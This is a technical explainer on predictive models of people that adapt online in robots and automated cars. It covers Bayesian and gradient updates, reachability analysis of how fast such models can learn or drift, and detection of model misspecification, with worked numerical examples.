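# Predictive models of people that keep learning in use: what they can learn, how fast they drift, and how to bound the change

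## How a model of a person keeps learning while in use

A predictive human model estimates what a person is likely to do next, given the situation and some adjustable parameters. The parameters represent things about the person that can't be observed directly, such as where a pedestrian is heading, how cautious a driver is, or how much room a walker likes to keep from obstacles. Robots and automated vehicles use these predictions to plan their own movements, and many adjust the parameters during operation based on the behaviour of the people they interact with. Engineers call this online adaptation.

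A standard example is a crossing without traffic lights, where an automated car is about to turn left and an oncoming human driver may go straight on or also turn left. Where the automated car can safely go depends on what the driver does. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) simulated this scene with a car that receives a new observation of the other driver every 0.0891 seconds, or about eleven times a second. The car uses the current parameters of its model of the driver to compute how likely the driver is to take each path. It plans a manoeuvre based on that prediction and carries out the first fraction of a second of the plan. It then observes what the driver did, updates the parameters and repeats the process, so the second prediction comes from a slightly different model than the first.

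The cycle does not depend on the size of the model. *AdaJEPA* (2026) describes a planner that follows the same cycle using a neural network, though the network predicts how the planner's surroundings will respond to its actions and is not a model of people. In each round, the planner chooses a plan, executes the first action, observes the result, trains the network for a few steps, and replans. Every episode starts from the same pretrained network, so nothing learned in one episode carries over to the next. If a car kept its updates instead, it would start predicting each new driver's behavior with parameters fitted to the last driver.

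### From goals to actions

To get from a hidden goal to a prediction, the model needs a rule that connects what people want with what they do. A common choice is the noisily rational model. It assumes that people mostly do what serves their goal, and that they make a mistake more often the less it costs them. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, write it as

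P(u | x; β, θ) = exp(β · Q(x, u; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(x, u′; θ))

Here x is the situation, u is an action, and θ is the hidden parameter, such as the person's goal. Q is the value of the action to a person with that goal, counting what comes afterwards. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of β times its value, and the sum over every action u′ open to the person makes the probabilities add up to one. For someone walking to a known spot, Fisac and colleagues set the value of a step to minus the sum of its length and the straight-line distance that remains after it, so a step in the wrong direction scores low.

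The coefficient β controls how strictly the person follows the goal. In an invented example at the crossing, holding the wheel straight has value 0 and steering left has value −1 for a driver who is going straight on, and the values swap for a driver who is turning left. With β = 1, the model gives the straight-going driver a 73% chance of holding the wheel straight. With β = 5, that chance rises to 99.3%. With β = 0, both actions get 50%, so the goal makes no difference. β is traditionally called the rationality coefficient, but Fisac and colleagues prefer to read it as a measure of how well the model explains the person, which becomes useful when no available goal fits.

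### Two ways to update

When the parameter has only a few possible values, the system can hold a probability for each, and these probabilities are its belief. After every observation, the system updates the belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that this hypothesis gave to the observed action, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the car at the crossing starts with a belief of 50% in each manoeuvre, β is 1, and the other driver steers left. The product is 0.73 × 0.5 for "turning left" and 0.27 × 0.5 for "going straight", so after rescaling the belief in a left turn is 73%. Two more observations of the same kind raise it to 88% and then 95%.

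The size of each change in belief depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the action is under one hypothesis than under the other. In this example it is about 2.7. With β = 5 it would be about 148, and a single movement of the wheel would raise the belief from 50% to over 99%. A designer who picks a high β because drivers seem purposeful therefore also makes the model learn very fast, perhaps without meaning to.

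*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule in a motion planner, with two hypotheses for each surrounding driver: cautious or aggressive. The planner calculates the other driver's acceleration from the change in velocity and compares it with each hypothesis's prediction. In the paper's driver model, cautious and aggressive drivers behave identically until the automated car comes up ahead of them in the neighbouring lane. Then the cautious driver drops back to open a gap, and the aggressive driver speeds up to close it. Before that, the likelihood ratio is one, and the belief doesn't change however long the car watches. What a model learns about a person can therefore depend on what the machine does as well as on the person, so the planner sometimes edges towards the other lane partly to find out what the driver will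 do.

A parameter that varies continuously, or a vector of many parameters, does not fit into a short list of hypotheses. Here the system can hold one current estimate and shift it after each observation in the direction that would have made the observed action more probable:

new estimate = old estimate + α × gradient

The gradient gives that direction, and α is a step size the designer chooses. Bajcsy and colleagues apply this to a walker who trades a direct route against distance from obstacles, with weight w on the obstacles and 1 − w on the goal. In a simplified version with β = 1, the walker chooses between a direct step worth 1 − w and a wide step worth w. At w = 0.5, the model gives each step a probability of one half. If the walker takes the wide step, the gradient of that step's log probability is 1, so with α = 0.1 the estimate of w rises to 0.6. A second wide step raises it to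 0.69, a slightly smaller change, because the model already gave that step a probability above one half.

Relying on a single estimate can lead to collisions at the crossing. In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,500 encounters there with an opponent who either turned left or drove straight on. In the dangerous encounters, where a left-turning opponent arrived first, a car that planned with its whole belief never collided, while a car that used gradient descent to find the one goal that best explained recent motion collided in 17.05%. Before the opponent enters the crossing, many goals explain the motion about equally well, so the search settles on one more or less arbitrarily. In the encounter they illustrate, it settled on "straight on", and by the time the estimate had moved to the correct goal, the car could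 no longer get out of the way.

In the same trials, a car that learned nothing about its particular opponent and guessed from how drivers behave in general collided 17.83% of the time, so learning by best fit was hardly better than not learning. A car that acted on the single most probable goal in a proper belief collided only 0.78% of the time. Committing to one answer therefore did less harm than ignoring how often drivers turn left. The comparison somewhat favours the belief-based cars, because the opponents' goals came from the same mix as the training data. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) makes a similar case for adapting models in general, arguing that probabilistic updates let a system average over several models and estimate its own uncertainty.

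### Why designers let the model change

Drivers differ substantially in how much room they leave to the vehicle ahead. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 drivers in a simulator and fitted a car-following model to the 56 who had followed another vehicle closely. The time gap at which a driver settled ranged from 1.0 second at the 10th percentile to 2.4 seconds at the 90th. At the typical speed in the data, 26.3 metres per second, those gaps are 26 and 63 metres. A fixed model set to the median of 1.6 seconds would predict gaps that are far too long for some drivers and far too short for others.

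Adaptation can recover part of this. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026) tested a model trained on the first 80% of a person's interactions. On the remaining 20%, the model predicted the next action correctly 38.7% of the time, compared with 31.2% for the better of two generic models. Places and circumstances differ too. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) reports that prediction models can perform much worse with kinds of road user and surroundings they weren't trained on, and treats adaptation during use as a regular stage in a deployed model's life cycle.

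The gain is not always large. When Chen and colleagues gave every driver an individual time gap, the error on held-out episodes fell only from 0.352 to 0.339, and the prediction improved for 27 of 49 drivers. This seems to be because drivers are not very consistent. Of the variation in the desired gap, 16% was between drivers, 29% between drives by the same driver, and 55% between stretches of following within a single drive. Some of that last share is estimation error, because the stretches were short. Even so, if a model adapts quickly to a driver, much of what it learns will reflect the circumstances of the last half minute.

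### What adaptation does to testing

A test result holds only for the parameter values tested. Suppose a team tests the car at the crossing with its belief at 50% for each manoeuvre and finds that it always leaves enough room. After three observations in a real encounter, its belief in one manoeuvre has risen to 95%, and it no longer guards much against the other. The team's test did not cover the model with these updated values.

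The update rule itself stays the same, so the team could test it together with the starting values, as Bajcsy and colleagues do. This is harder than testing a fixed model, because what the model learns depends on what people do, and a test on recorded traffic covers only the behaviour in the recording. In 2021, Bajcsy and colleagues knew of research that verified human models which had finished learning offline, but of none on what a model could still learn. Ordinary benchmarks do not fill this gap. As Wang and colleagues point out, they score the predictor separately from the planner that will act on its output, so a better score need not mean that the car drives better, even before the model adapts.

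### Three events that look alike

Suppose the model's belief that the other driver will turn left climbs from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95%. The driver may really be turning left, in which case the model has learned the truth. Or the driver may be going straight and steering around a cyclist whom the model does not represent, in which case the belief is now wrong. Or the driver may have meant to go straight, seen a queue ahead and decided to turn, in which case the model has followed a real change in the person. The belief climbs the same way in all three cases because the update rule receives only the action and the situation as the model represents it, and these are identical. Drift is the general word for such movement under live data, whether towards the truth or away from it.

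A model can learn something false about a person from ordinary events. Fisac and colleagues had people walk around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, and under the robot's model this sensible detour looked irrational. The model was misspecified, meaning that none of its parameter values described the person correctly. A model can also mistake a person's circumstances for their character. *DriveDNA* (2026) found that the type of road situation, the speed range and the vehicle together explained 29 to 60% of the variance in simple statistics of driving behaviour. After the researchers removed those influences, enough individual variation remained to identify drivers at four times the rate of chance. But a model that adapts on the raw statistics may attribute the effects of a heavy vehicle or a crowded road to the driver's temperament.

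Real change in the person is just as common. The drivers in Chen and colleagues' simulator shortened their average gap by 0.13 seconds with each drive, probably because they were getting used to the simulator. Some systems are built to track such changes. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes one that keeps re-estimating a driver's cognitive state after the car hands back control. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) adds to Bayes' rule a probability that the driver's intention (keep the lane, move left, move right) has changed since the last observation. Fisac and colleagues get a similar effect by flattening the belief slightly between updates, so older observations count for less.

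Allowing for change in this way makes the model respond much faster when a person changes plans. In the crossing example with β = 1, plain Bayes' rule brings the belief to 99.97% after the driver steers left eight times. If the driver then changes course, it takes eight contrary observations to bring the belief back to 50%. If the rule allows a 5% chance of a switch between observations, the belief levels off near 97% and drops below 50% at the third contrary observation. However, three stray movements by a driver who has not changed plans will also push it below 50%.

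Sometimes a model corrects its belief about a person while that person is also changing. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) follows a belief about another driver that starts out undecided, shifts towards "aggressive" after the car's first probing move, then towards "neutral", and ends at "cooperative" as the driver yields. The driver may have been cooperative all along, with a first reaction that misled the model, or the car's persistence may have persuaded a reluctant driver to give way. The paper presents probing as a way both to find out the driver's intention and to influence it, and the sequence of beliefs alone is not enough to separate these effects.

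A system needs evidence from outside the loop, such as a turn signal or the driver's eventual path, to tell the cases apart. In one of Jain and colleagues' experiments, the colour of the other car indicated its intention, as a turn signal would. A car that could use the camera image had no collisions in the dangerous encounters, compared with 1.57% for one that had only motion data. The distinction matters because an engineer would keep a correct update, undo a false one, and discard the older data after a real change in the person.

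Cursor Tab, part of a code editor, predicts a programmer's next action, shows the prediction as a suggestion, and trains on whether the programmer accepts it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it handles over 400 million requests a day, and that rolling out a new version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

Anyone who builds such a system or judges whether it is safe therefore needs to know which conclusions the model could reach, given everything the people around it might plausibly do. They also need to know how fast it could reach them, because this determines how long the model takes to learn something correct and how long people have to intervene before it learns something false. Finally, they need to know what limits the change in the model's parameters, because an update rule like the two above does not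 distinguish values that are safe to act on from values that are not.

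## Working out what the model can learn and how long it takes

An engineer can work out what a small model could learn, and how quickly, before deployment. The update rule is known in advance, so the engineer only has to decide what people might plausibly do and then calculate how the model would change in response. In the simplest cases, the calculation takes a few lines.

### A calculation by hand

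The sums are easiest with odds. The odds of a left turn are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so a belief of 50% means odds of 1 and a belief of 90% means odds of 9. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If every observation has the same ratio r, the odds after n observations are the starting odds times r to the power n. Suppose the oncoming driver at the crossing is turning left, and each observation is 1.5 times as probable under "turning left" as under "going straight". Starting from a belief of 50%, the odds are 7.6 after five observations and 11.4 after six, so the belief passes 90% (odds of 9) at the sixth. At ten observations a second, that takes 0.6 seconds. If the driver's movement is more ambiguous and the ratio is only 1.1, reaching 90% takes 24 observations.

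| Starting belief in the true manoeuvre | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 observations (0.6 s) | 24 observations (2.4 s) |
| 10% | 11 observations (1.1 s) | 47 observations (4.7 s) |
| 1% | 17 observations (1.7 s) | 72 observations (7.2 s) |

A poor starting belief slows learning less than one might expect, because the evidence multiplies. At a ratio of 1.5, learning from a prior of one in a million takes only 40 observations, or 4 seconds. Ambiguity slows learning more, since lowering the ratio from 1.5 to 1.1 makes it about four times as slow from any starting point. If learning takes 2.4 seconds instead of 0.6, an oncoming car at 6 metres per second covers 14.4 metres in that time instead of 3.6.

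In two cases the model never learns. If the ratio is exactly 1, the odds don't change, as with Zhu and colleagues' drivers before the automated car comes up ahead of them. If the starting belief is zero, the odds are zero and multiplying can't raise them. This can happen because a designer left a manoeuvre off the list or a programmer rounded a tiny probability down to zero. Keeping every probability above some small floor prevents this and has little downside, as the one-in-a-million case suggests.

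In a model that allows for changes of mind, the belief can also stop rising before it reaches the level a planner needs. With the same 5% chance of a switch as in the earlier example and a ratio of 1.5, the belief takes 12 observations to get from 50% to 90%, twice as many as before, and levels off just under 91%. At a ratio of 1.1 it levels off at about 70%, so a planner that waits for 90% would never commit, even though the driver has one fixed intention and every observation favours it.

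The times in seconds depend on how often the system observes the driver, because the formula treats each observation as new evidence. If a designer doubles the camera's frame rate and leaves the ratio at 1.5, the time to reach 90% falls from 0.6 to 0.3 seconds. But consecutive frames of a car in a steady turn are almost identical, so the extra frames add little information. The calculated times therefore show when the model becomes confident, which can be earlier than the evidence justifies.

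### Treating the update rule as something to steer

In a real encounter the likelihood ratio changes from moment to moment, because it depends on what the person does and where they are. Bajcsy and colleagues handle this by treating the update rule as a control engineer treats a vehicle's laws of motion, which determine how inputs change the vehicle's state. Here the state is the model's current estimate and the input is the human behaviour that the robot observes, and they call the update rule the learning dynamics. A control engineer can compute where a vehicle could get to under every use of the wheel and pedals, and the same mathematics gives the estimates that a model could reach under every behaviour of the person. The computation searches through what the person might do, and does not assume that the robot controls them.

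The method starts by joining the person's physical state x to the estimate θ̂, to give a joint state z = (x, θ̂). An action u changes both parts at once:

next x = f_H(x, u)
next θ̂ = f_L(θ̂, x, u)

The function f_H describes how the person moves, and f_L is the update rule. They have to be considered together because how much the model learns from a driver's next action depends on the driver's position. The model learns little from a driver holding the wheel straight 50 metres from the junction, but a good deal once the car is past the point where a left turn would begin.

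Next, the engineer defines a target set, which contains every joint state in which the model counts as having learned. If the goal is at least 90% belief in a left turn, the target set includes every joint state with such a belief, wherever the car is. A function l(z) measures the distance to the target set and is zero or negative inside it. In this example, the engineer can use l(z) = 0.9 − b, where b is the belief in a left turn.

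The last step is to compute a value V for every joint state, working backwards from the end of a chosen time horizon T:

V at time T: V(z) = l(z)
V at earlier times: V(z) = the smaller of l(z) and the minimum, over the permitted actions u, of V one observation later at f(z, u)

The value is the closest the system gets to the target if the person's actions bring it there as directly as possible. A value of zero or less means the system reaches the target in the time that remains. The time to learn is the shortest horizon for which the value at the actual starting state is zero or less.

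A version small enough to do by hand ignores the driver's position and gives a left-turning driver two possible actions, a clear one with ratio 1.5 and an ambiguous one with ratio 1.1. With one observation left, the clear action raises the belief to 90% if it starts above 85.7%. With two observations left, the belief can start as low as 80%, and with three, 72.7%. This threshold keeps falling as observations are added, and it first falls below the starting belief of 50% with six left, when it reaches 44%. So learning takes six observations, as before, but a single backward pass now gives the answer for every starting belief. With positions included, it would also give the answer for every position.

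This method, called dynamic programming, avoids checking every possible sequence of actions. Three steering actions over 20 observations give about 3.5 billion sequences, but many pass through the same joint states, and the computation handles each state once per time step.

Picking whichever action moves the estimate closest to the target at each step can take more steps than necessary. *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (Lessard, Zhang and Zhu, 2018) compares this step-by-step method with optimal control for a model that fits a linear relationship by gradient descent. The aim was to find the shortest series of training examples that would move the model's two weights from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The step-by-step method needed 219 examples, while optimal control found a series of 151, along a path that looks like a detour. From two other starting points, the figures were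 241 against 153 and 310 against 259. An engineer who used the step-by-step method to estimate how soon a model could reach some undesirable setting would therefore overestimate the time, by 45% in the first case.

### Fastest and slowest learning

The calculation so far gives the best-case time to learn, because taking the minimum over the person's actions assumes that they behave as informatively as possible. For the worst case, Bajcsy and colleagues replace the minimum with a maximum, so the person always picks the permitted action that keeps the estimate from the target for longest. In the two-action example, the region of beliefs certain to reach 90% now grows slowly. It extends down to 89.1% with one observation left and 88.1% with two, and includes the starting belief of 50% only with 24.

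The engineer doesn't know the person's goal, so the calculation has to find the worst-case time for each possible goal. The largest of these times is an upper limit whichever goal the person has. Bajcsy and colleagues use this limit to decide how long a car at a crossing should guard against both manoeuvres.

Best-case times are useful as lower limits on how long learning takes. If even the most helpful person needs three seconds to reveal their goal in some corner of a room, a planner that requires the goal within two seconds won't work there. Bajcsy and colleagues also compute how soon a model could detect that its assumptions don't fit, since a robot can't react to a mismatch before then. If the target set contains a false belief, the best-case time is the soonest the model could assign that belief high probability, and so the most time a safety engineer can count on for stepping in.

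All of these times refer to the first moment the estimate enters the target, and it may leave again. If some permitted actions have a ratio below 1, a driver can bring the belief up to 91% and then, with one odd movement, back down to 80%. A planner that commits irrevocably at 90% relies on the belief staying in the target, so the engineer has to check separately whether any permitted action can push it out.

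### Everything the model could come to believe

The engineer can also run the same system forwards, applying every permitted action to the present joint state, collecting all the joint states that result, and repeating this from each of them. The joint states reached after a given time are the reachable set. In Bajcsy and colleagues' formulation, the starting state replaces the target in the value function, and the states with a value of zero or less are reachable.

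For two goals, this can again be done by hand. Suppose the belief in a left turn starts at 50% and each observation has a ratio of at most 1.5 for or against it. After three observations the belief can be anywhere from 23% to 77%, and after six, from 8% to 92%. At ten observations a second, this model could be more than 90% sure of either manoeuvre, including the wrong one, within 0.6 seconds. A team that has tested its planner only with beliefs between 20% and 80% has covered about the first 0.3 seconds of an encounter.

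*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the joint treatment of person and belief, and used forward sets to predict where a person could walk. At each step, the method discards actions that are too improbable under the belief the model would hold by then, and treats the rest as equally possible. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) explains why the belief has to be updated at each predicted step. If the robot discarded actions using only its initial belief, it would in effect be predicting a person who draws a new goal at random at every step. Someone who has just taken three steps towards the door is more likely to take a fourth, and the updated belief captures that.

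### Deciding what people might do

Every one of these results depends on the list of permitted actions. If the person may do anything at all, the worst case is usually infinite, because a left-turning driver could imitate a straight-going one indefinitely. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore permit only the actions that the model considers probable enough for somebody with the goal in question:

permitted actions = all u with P(u | x, θ*) ≥ δ

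Here θ* is the true goal and δ is a threshold the designer chooses. A higher threshold means a more predictable person and a shorter worst-case time.

The worst-case number of observations can change abruptly with the threshold δ. In the crossing example with β = 1, a driver who intends to go straight steers left with 27% probability. If δ is 0.3, the driver may only hold the wheel straight, and the worst case is three observations. If δ is 0.2, the driver may also steer left. Steering left shifts the belief the wrong way, and the driver may do it without limit, so the worst case is infinite.

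The shorter limit covers few people, because the model predicts that only 39% of straight-going drivers would stay inside the permitted set for three observations in a row. The others may well reveal their goal a moment later, but the three-observation limit does not apply to them. The share of people who stay inside a given set shrinks with time. If a set contains 99% of single actions, and actions are independent as the model assumes, only 79% of people will stay inside it for 24 observations. A designer should therefore test the threshold on whole encounters, using recordings of people whose final goals are known and counting the encounters in which no action fell below δ.

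Thresholds don't transfer between models either. A δ of 0.15 excludes only fairly unusual actions when there are three to choose from, but it might exclude nearly all of 36 possible headings, since a person moving at random takes each with a probability of under 3%.

Bansal and colleagues worked through a case in which a robot must decide whether a pedestrian is walking straight ahead with small deviations or moving in random directions. The pedestrian is in fact walking straight, but the robot starts with only a 10% belief in this, and the target is 90%. Learning takes 3.2 seconds at best, when the pedestrian walks exactly straight, and 11.2 seconds at worst, when the pedestrian walks at an angle of 15 degrees, the least likely action the threshold still allows. The worst case is often at the edge of the permitted set, so a reviewer of such an analysis can look at the behaviour there and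 ask whether real people do that or something more confusing.

The consequences of people stepping outside the set depend on how the robot uses it. Bajcsy tested the forward sets, with a low threshold of 0.02, on simulated pedestrians who either headed for goals missing from the model or walked around obstacles missing from the map. As people departed further from the model, ordinary Bayesian predictions became inaccurate faster than the forward sets did. In a companion test, where the pedestrian's goal was in the model but the amount of random deviation varied, the sets were about twice as large as the Bayesian predictions and covered about 45% of the area that the pedestrian could physically have reached. The low threshold therefore made the forward sets more tolerant of odd behaviour but left the robot with more space to avoid.

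A second test isolates the effect of leaving the permitted set, because the researchers solved the underlying problem almost exactly. In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) simulated a car approaching someone crossing a road, who could be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. They computed a driving policy that is safe as long as the person acts only in ways that fit a type to which the car currently assigns at least 20% probability. The policy never failed in 1,000 encounters where this assumption held. It failed in 3.3% of encounters when the simulated people could also act like types to which the car assigned a probability as low as 5%.

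### When the estimate is a weight

The same method applies to a model that adjusts a continuous weight by gradient steps. Bajcsy and colleagues ran it on the walker who trades a direct route against distance from obstacles, in a simulated bookshop with about four observations per second. They wanted to find the starting value of the obstacle weight w that would let the model adapt fastest to any kind of walker. For each starting value, they computed the reachable set over 7.2 seconds and recorded the earliest time the model could reach each of the other values.

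If the model starts at w = 0.9, the value for a walker who cares mostly about avoiding obstacles, it needs about 4.7 seconds (about 19 observations) to reach 0.1, the value for a walker who cares mostly about the goal. If it starts at w = 0.25, it can reach any other value in under 2.2 seconds (fewer than nine observations).

The shop's layout causes this asymmetry. Shelves block the walker's direct path, so even someone who cares only about the goal must begin by walking around them. Those first steps don't correct a model that initially assumes people are obstacle-averse. The two-step example from the previous section has no shelves and no such asymmetry. There, nine direct steps in a row bring w from 0.9 to below 0.1, and nine wide steps do the reverse. The best starting value therefore depends on the place as well as the people, so a team that moves the robot to another shop would need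 to repeat the calculation.

These are best-case times. Some sequence of observations can move the weight that fast, but observations of an actual walker could take much longer to do so. Faster adaptation is also not always safer, because if the weight can get from 0.25 to any value in 2.2 seconds, it can get to any wrong value in that time too. Bajcsy and colleagues were looking for a starting point that adapts quickly, but someone worried about a false update would see the same times as a reason to use a smaller step size.

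For gradient rules there is also a simple test of whether a single observation helps. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, derive it by requiring that the distance between the estimate and the true weights get smaller. With e for the current error (the true weights minus the estimate), g for the direction of the update and α for the step size, the condition is

α² ‖g‖² < 2α (e · g)

An update reduces the error only if it points at least roughly towards the true weights and doesn't overshoot them too far. With one weight, a true value of 0.6 and an estimate of 0.5, any upward step of less than 0.2 reduces the error. A step of 0.25 takes the estimate to 0.75, which is further from the true value. Once the estimate reaches the true value, no step can reduce the error. With a fixed step size, every further observation moves the estimate away again, so it fluctuates around the true value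 instead of settling.

The condition doesn't indicate how long learning takes, but a designer can use it to improve the learning rule. Before deployment, Mehta and colleagues trained a small neural network to add a correction to each update so that more human actions would satisfy the condition. They capped the correction at the size of the original update. Twelve volunteers then taught a robot arm three tasks by pushing it. With the new rule, they spent less time correcting the robot and got better results than with two earlier rules. In a simulated driving task, the advantage disappeared when drivers' actions were much noisier than in training or when drivers had preferences the designers had not expected. Mehta and colleagues also warn that too strong a correction would pull the estimate towards the expected preferences and stop people from teaching the robot anything else.

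### Paths that reveal a goal and paths that hide it

The value function gives both a time and the behaviour that leads to it. At every joint state, the engineer can look up which permitted action achieved the minimum or maximum. Following these actions from the start gives the whole path along which the model learns fastest or slowest.

Bajcsy and colleagues did this for a person walking through a living room towards one of two places, with a threshold of 0.15. Roboticists call the fastest path legible because it shows the person's goal early. A person heading for the goal on the left moves left immediately, although the shortest route starts forward. Earlier work on legibility rewarded a path for being clear along its whole length, whereas this version only minimises the time until the observer is sure, so that the observer can react as soon as possible. On the slowest path, the person zigzags,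 so that each step undoes some of the evidence from the step before.

The paper calls such paths deceptive, but a person can produce one without meaning to deceive, for example by zigzagging around toys on a carpet. The slowest path is useful mainly as a test case. It shows a team what sort of movement is hardest for its model to interpret, and the team can then check how often that movement occurs in ordinary recordings. Someone who wanted to mislead the model could use the same calculation.

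Other solution methods have produced similar behaviour. In one simulated encounter from Hu and colleagues, a person trained to cause a collision alternated between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements, which kept the car's estimate of the person's type uncertain. When the car turned left, the person had to respond, and the response showed that they were a pedestrian. Bajcsy and colleagues' method leaves out such informative manoeuvres because its robot only observes.

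### Larger models

The standard way to compute the value function is to store it on a grid that covers every combination of position and belief. With 50 grid points in each dimension, a four-dimensional grid for a car's two position coordinates, its heading and one belief has 6.25 million points. A third possible manoeuvre adds a second belief and raises the total to over 300 million, and 18 dimensions would need about 4 × 10³⁰. Hu and colleagues put the traditional limit at about five continuous dimensions. Bajcsy notes that the computation needed for the forward sets grows only in proportion to the length of the prediction but exponentially with the number of parameter values, so looking further ahead adds much less computation than considering more goals.

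The original analysis also restricts the person's true parameter to a finite list of values, so in the bookshop study the weight can take only certain fixed values. It also requires the update rule to be written out exactly. If a team changes the prior, the step size, the rationality coefficient or the frame rate, the learning times computed before the change no longer apply. Nobody could fill in such a grid for something like Cursor Tab, which pools data from all its users to retrain a neural network.

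Lessard and colleagues proved that, for a linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error, some fastest path lies in a two-dimensional plane, no matter how many weights the model has, so finding the best-case time takes little computation even for a large model. The proof treats learning as continuous, which is accurate for small steps, and assumes the teacher can choose any training example up to a certain size. A pedestrian in a corridor has far less freedom, so the result gives a minimum time for real people, who may take much longer, but no worst-case time.

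A more general approach replaces the grid with a neural network that approximates the value function. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, use one such solver, DeepReach, to compute the places a person could reach. Its running time depends more on how complicated the problem is than on the number of dimensions. Hu and colleagues trained two neural networks against each other in simulation, one that drives the car and one that controls the person and tries to cause a failure. Their method only needs to run the learning algorithm and observe its output, so it doesn't require a formula for the update rule.

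This method was applied to a problem with 18 dimensions, with two types of person and nine possible goals, and then to one with 200, where a large trajectory predictor called Motion Transformer replaced the Bayesian belief. In the 200-dimensional case, the predictor's output changes as it receives more of the scene, but its weights stay fixed, so the result provides little evidence about a network that retrains on live data. The result also covers only one intersection.

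The approximation loses the worst-case safety guarantee. An exact solution would have kept the car safe against anyone who stayed inside the permitted set, starting from any state it certified as safe. With the approximation in 18 dimensions, the car failed in 5.7% of encounters with an adversarial person who stayed inside the set, and in 36.4% when the adversary could leave it. The failure rate was 0.5% against a simulated person who walked to a goal with some random variation, so the approximation may be good enough for ordinary pedestrians.

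Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, recovers part of the guarantee by testing the trained system. The procedure draws random starting states from the region that the network classifies as safe, simulates an encounter from each and counts the failures. If N encounters produce no failure, the engineer can conclude that the true failure rate is below ε, with at most a (1 − ε)^N chance of being wrong. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% with 99.9% confidence takes 688 simulated encounters without a failure. The formula also allows for some failures, but then requires more simulations.

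Hu applied this to the 18-dimensional crossing, with an opponent that had learned to keep the car's belief close to even. When the test treated all failures alike, it certified only a small safe region, because failures from slow or mistaken learning counted against the whole region. Focusing the test on situations where the car could be expected to learn reliably produced a considerably larger safe region. The certificate is statistical and applies to encounters like the simulated ones, so it holds on a real road only if people there are no harder to read than the simulated opponent.

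## Noticing that the model does not fit the person

Calculations of how long a model will take to learn about a person assume that one of the model's hypotheses about that person is true. If none of them is, the model keeps learning and can become almost certain of a false one.

### Why more data does not help

Suppose a driver turns left at a junction on 60% of trips, and the model allows only two kinds of driver: those who turn left 30% of the time and those who turn left 80% of the time. Each left turn is 2.67 times as probable under the 80% hypothesis. Each trip straight on is 3.5 times as probable under the 30% hypothesis. After 100 trips with 60 left turns, a belief that started even has reached odds of

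(0.8/0.3)^60 × (0.2/0.7)^40 ≈ 6,200

to one in favour of 80%, which is false. After 200 trips at the same rate, the odds are about 39 million to one.

Statisticians measure how badly a hypothesis fits with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares the true probability P of each outcome y with the hypothesis's probability Q, and averages over what the person really does:

D = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

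For this driver, the divergence is 0.105 for the 80% hypothesis and 0.192 for the 30% hypothesis. An average trip adds the difference, 0.087, to the log odds in favour of the 80% hypothesis, so the belief moves steadily towards it, although both hypotheses are wrong. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved more generally that belief under a wrong model concentrates in the long run on a limited set of hypotheses. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, describe these as the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters, so enlarging a model helps only if it brings some hypothesis closer to the person.

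The belief can also be extreme long before it is stable. In about 9% of runs of 100 trips, this driver will by chance make 53 or fewer left turns, and 53 left turns give odds of nearly 1,000 to one for the 30% hypothesis. Two identical cars that recorded the same driver in different months could therefore end up with nearly all the probability on different hypotheses. If the driver turned left on 56.1% of trips, the two hypotheses would fit equally well and the belief would swing between them indefinitely; Berk gave an example of a belief that never settles.

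A more cautious update rule can do better. Bervoets and colleagues analyse one that moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer each time:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update

If γ shrinks at a suitable rate, such as 1/n after n observations, the model's overall prediction converges to the best mixture of its hypotheses. Here, that mixture puts 40% belief in the 30% hypothesis and 60% in the 80% hypothesis, which gives the correct 60% probability of a left turn although both hypotheses are wrong. Giving every observation less weight inside Bayes' rule doesn't have this effect, because the belief still ends up on the same false hypothesis. The cautious rule can't fit a driver who turns left on 90% of trips, because no mixture of 30% and 80% reaches 90%. With a shrinking γ, it also responds more and more slowly if the driver's habits change.

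### Letting surprise widen the predictions

Odds of 6,200 to one only compare the hypotheses with each other. To find out whether either one fits the driver, an engineer has to compare what the driver did with what each hypothesis predicted. If the driver really turned left on 80% of trips, 60 or fewer left turns in 100 would occur about four times in a million. The 30% hypothesis fits even worse. But that check needed 100 trips, and a robot near a pedestrian has to detect a poor fit within seconds.

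Fisac and colleagues detect a poor fit quickly by having the robot estimate β, the coefficient that controls how strictly the modelled person follows the goal. They call β the model confidence. The robot keeps a probability distribution over about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale, and updates it with Bayes' rule after every action the person takes. An action that makes little sense for the modelled goal is very improbable if β is high, so the distribution shifts to low values of β, which give more spread-out predictions.

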